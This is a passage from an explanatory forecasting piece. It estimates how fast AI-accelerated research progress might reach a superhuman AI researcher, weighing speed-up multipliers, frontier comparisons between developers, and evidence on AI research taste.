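The next table shows how much progress would fit between November 10, 2026 and three later dates, measured in years of progress at Anthropic's pace from March 2024 to October 2025.

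| Pace from November 2026 | By end of 2027 | By end of 2028 | By end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back to 1x | 1.1 years | 2.1 years | 4.1 years |
| Constant 1.4x | 1.6 years | 3.0 years | 5.8 years |
| Constant 2x | 2.3 years | 4.3 years | 8.3 years |
| Starts at 2x and doubles every year | 3.5 years | 9.8 years | 48 years |

Someone who expects a SAR by the end of 2027 must therefore believe that it requires at most about 2.3 years of progress at the old pace if the speed-up stays at 2x, or 3.5 years if the speed-up doubles every year. For 2027, this assumed distance matters more than whether the speed-up keeps growing. Growth matters far more by 2030, because it could make a milestone that is decades away at the old pace arrive this decade.

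The Indian Express reports that METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop further gains over the next year, and some signs that AI working alone would soon contribute more. This suggests the speed-up will keep growing. But Cunningham and colleagues found the feedback only a little over half as strong as it needs to be, though their figures mostly reflect weaker models.

Forecasters also differ over whether Anthropic represents the frontier. Zvi reports in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.2 on the ECI in November. Anthropic had been improving at nearly twice the public frontier's pace for a year, so it should have been well ahead. The tie suggests that some of its faster progress was catching up, that its lead is in unreleased models, or that the AECI exaggerates its gains.

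There are weaker signs that Anthropic's rivals are speeding up too. *2027*, a post on The Random Archivist's personal blog, reports that OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as High for AI self-improvement, one level below Critical. It also quotes Google's co-founder Sergey Brin as saying that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill" (RSI is recursive self-improvement). Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI was already speeding up the company's training and releases. None of these statements includes a rate. But OpenAI has published how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, has improved over time, and has asked other companies to do the same. Comparable records from several developers would show whether the acceleration extends beyond Anthropic.

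The hardest disagreement to settle is whether progress on checkable tasks carries over to research taste. The dates in 2027 are plausible if taste improves as fast as performance on those tasks. But if taste is still improving at its old pace, Anthropic's benchmark scores could keep rising twice as fast without a SAR arriving much sooner.

The direct evidence on AI's research taste is mixed. In P-Zero Research's preliminary results, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on checkable questions. Claude Opus 4.8 did badly on the open questions that Kirgis and colleagues set, but it was older than the models behind METR's estimate. Repeating the Kirgis experiment with Anthropic's latest internal model would test the filtered AI Futures Model's assumption that AI already had the taste of a median researcher in September 2026.
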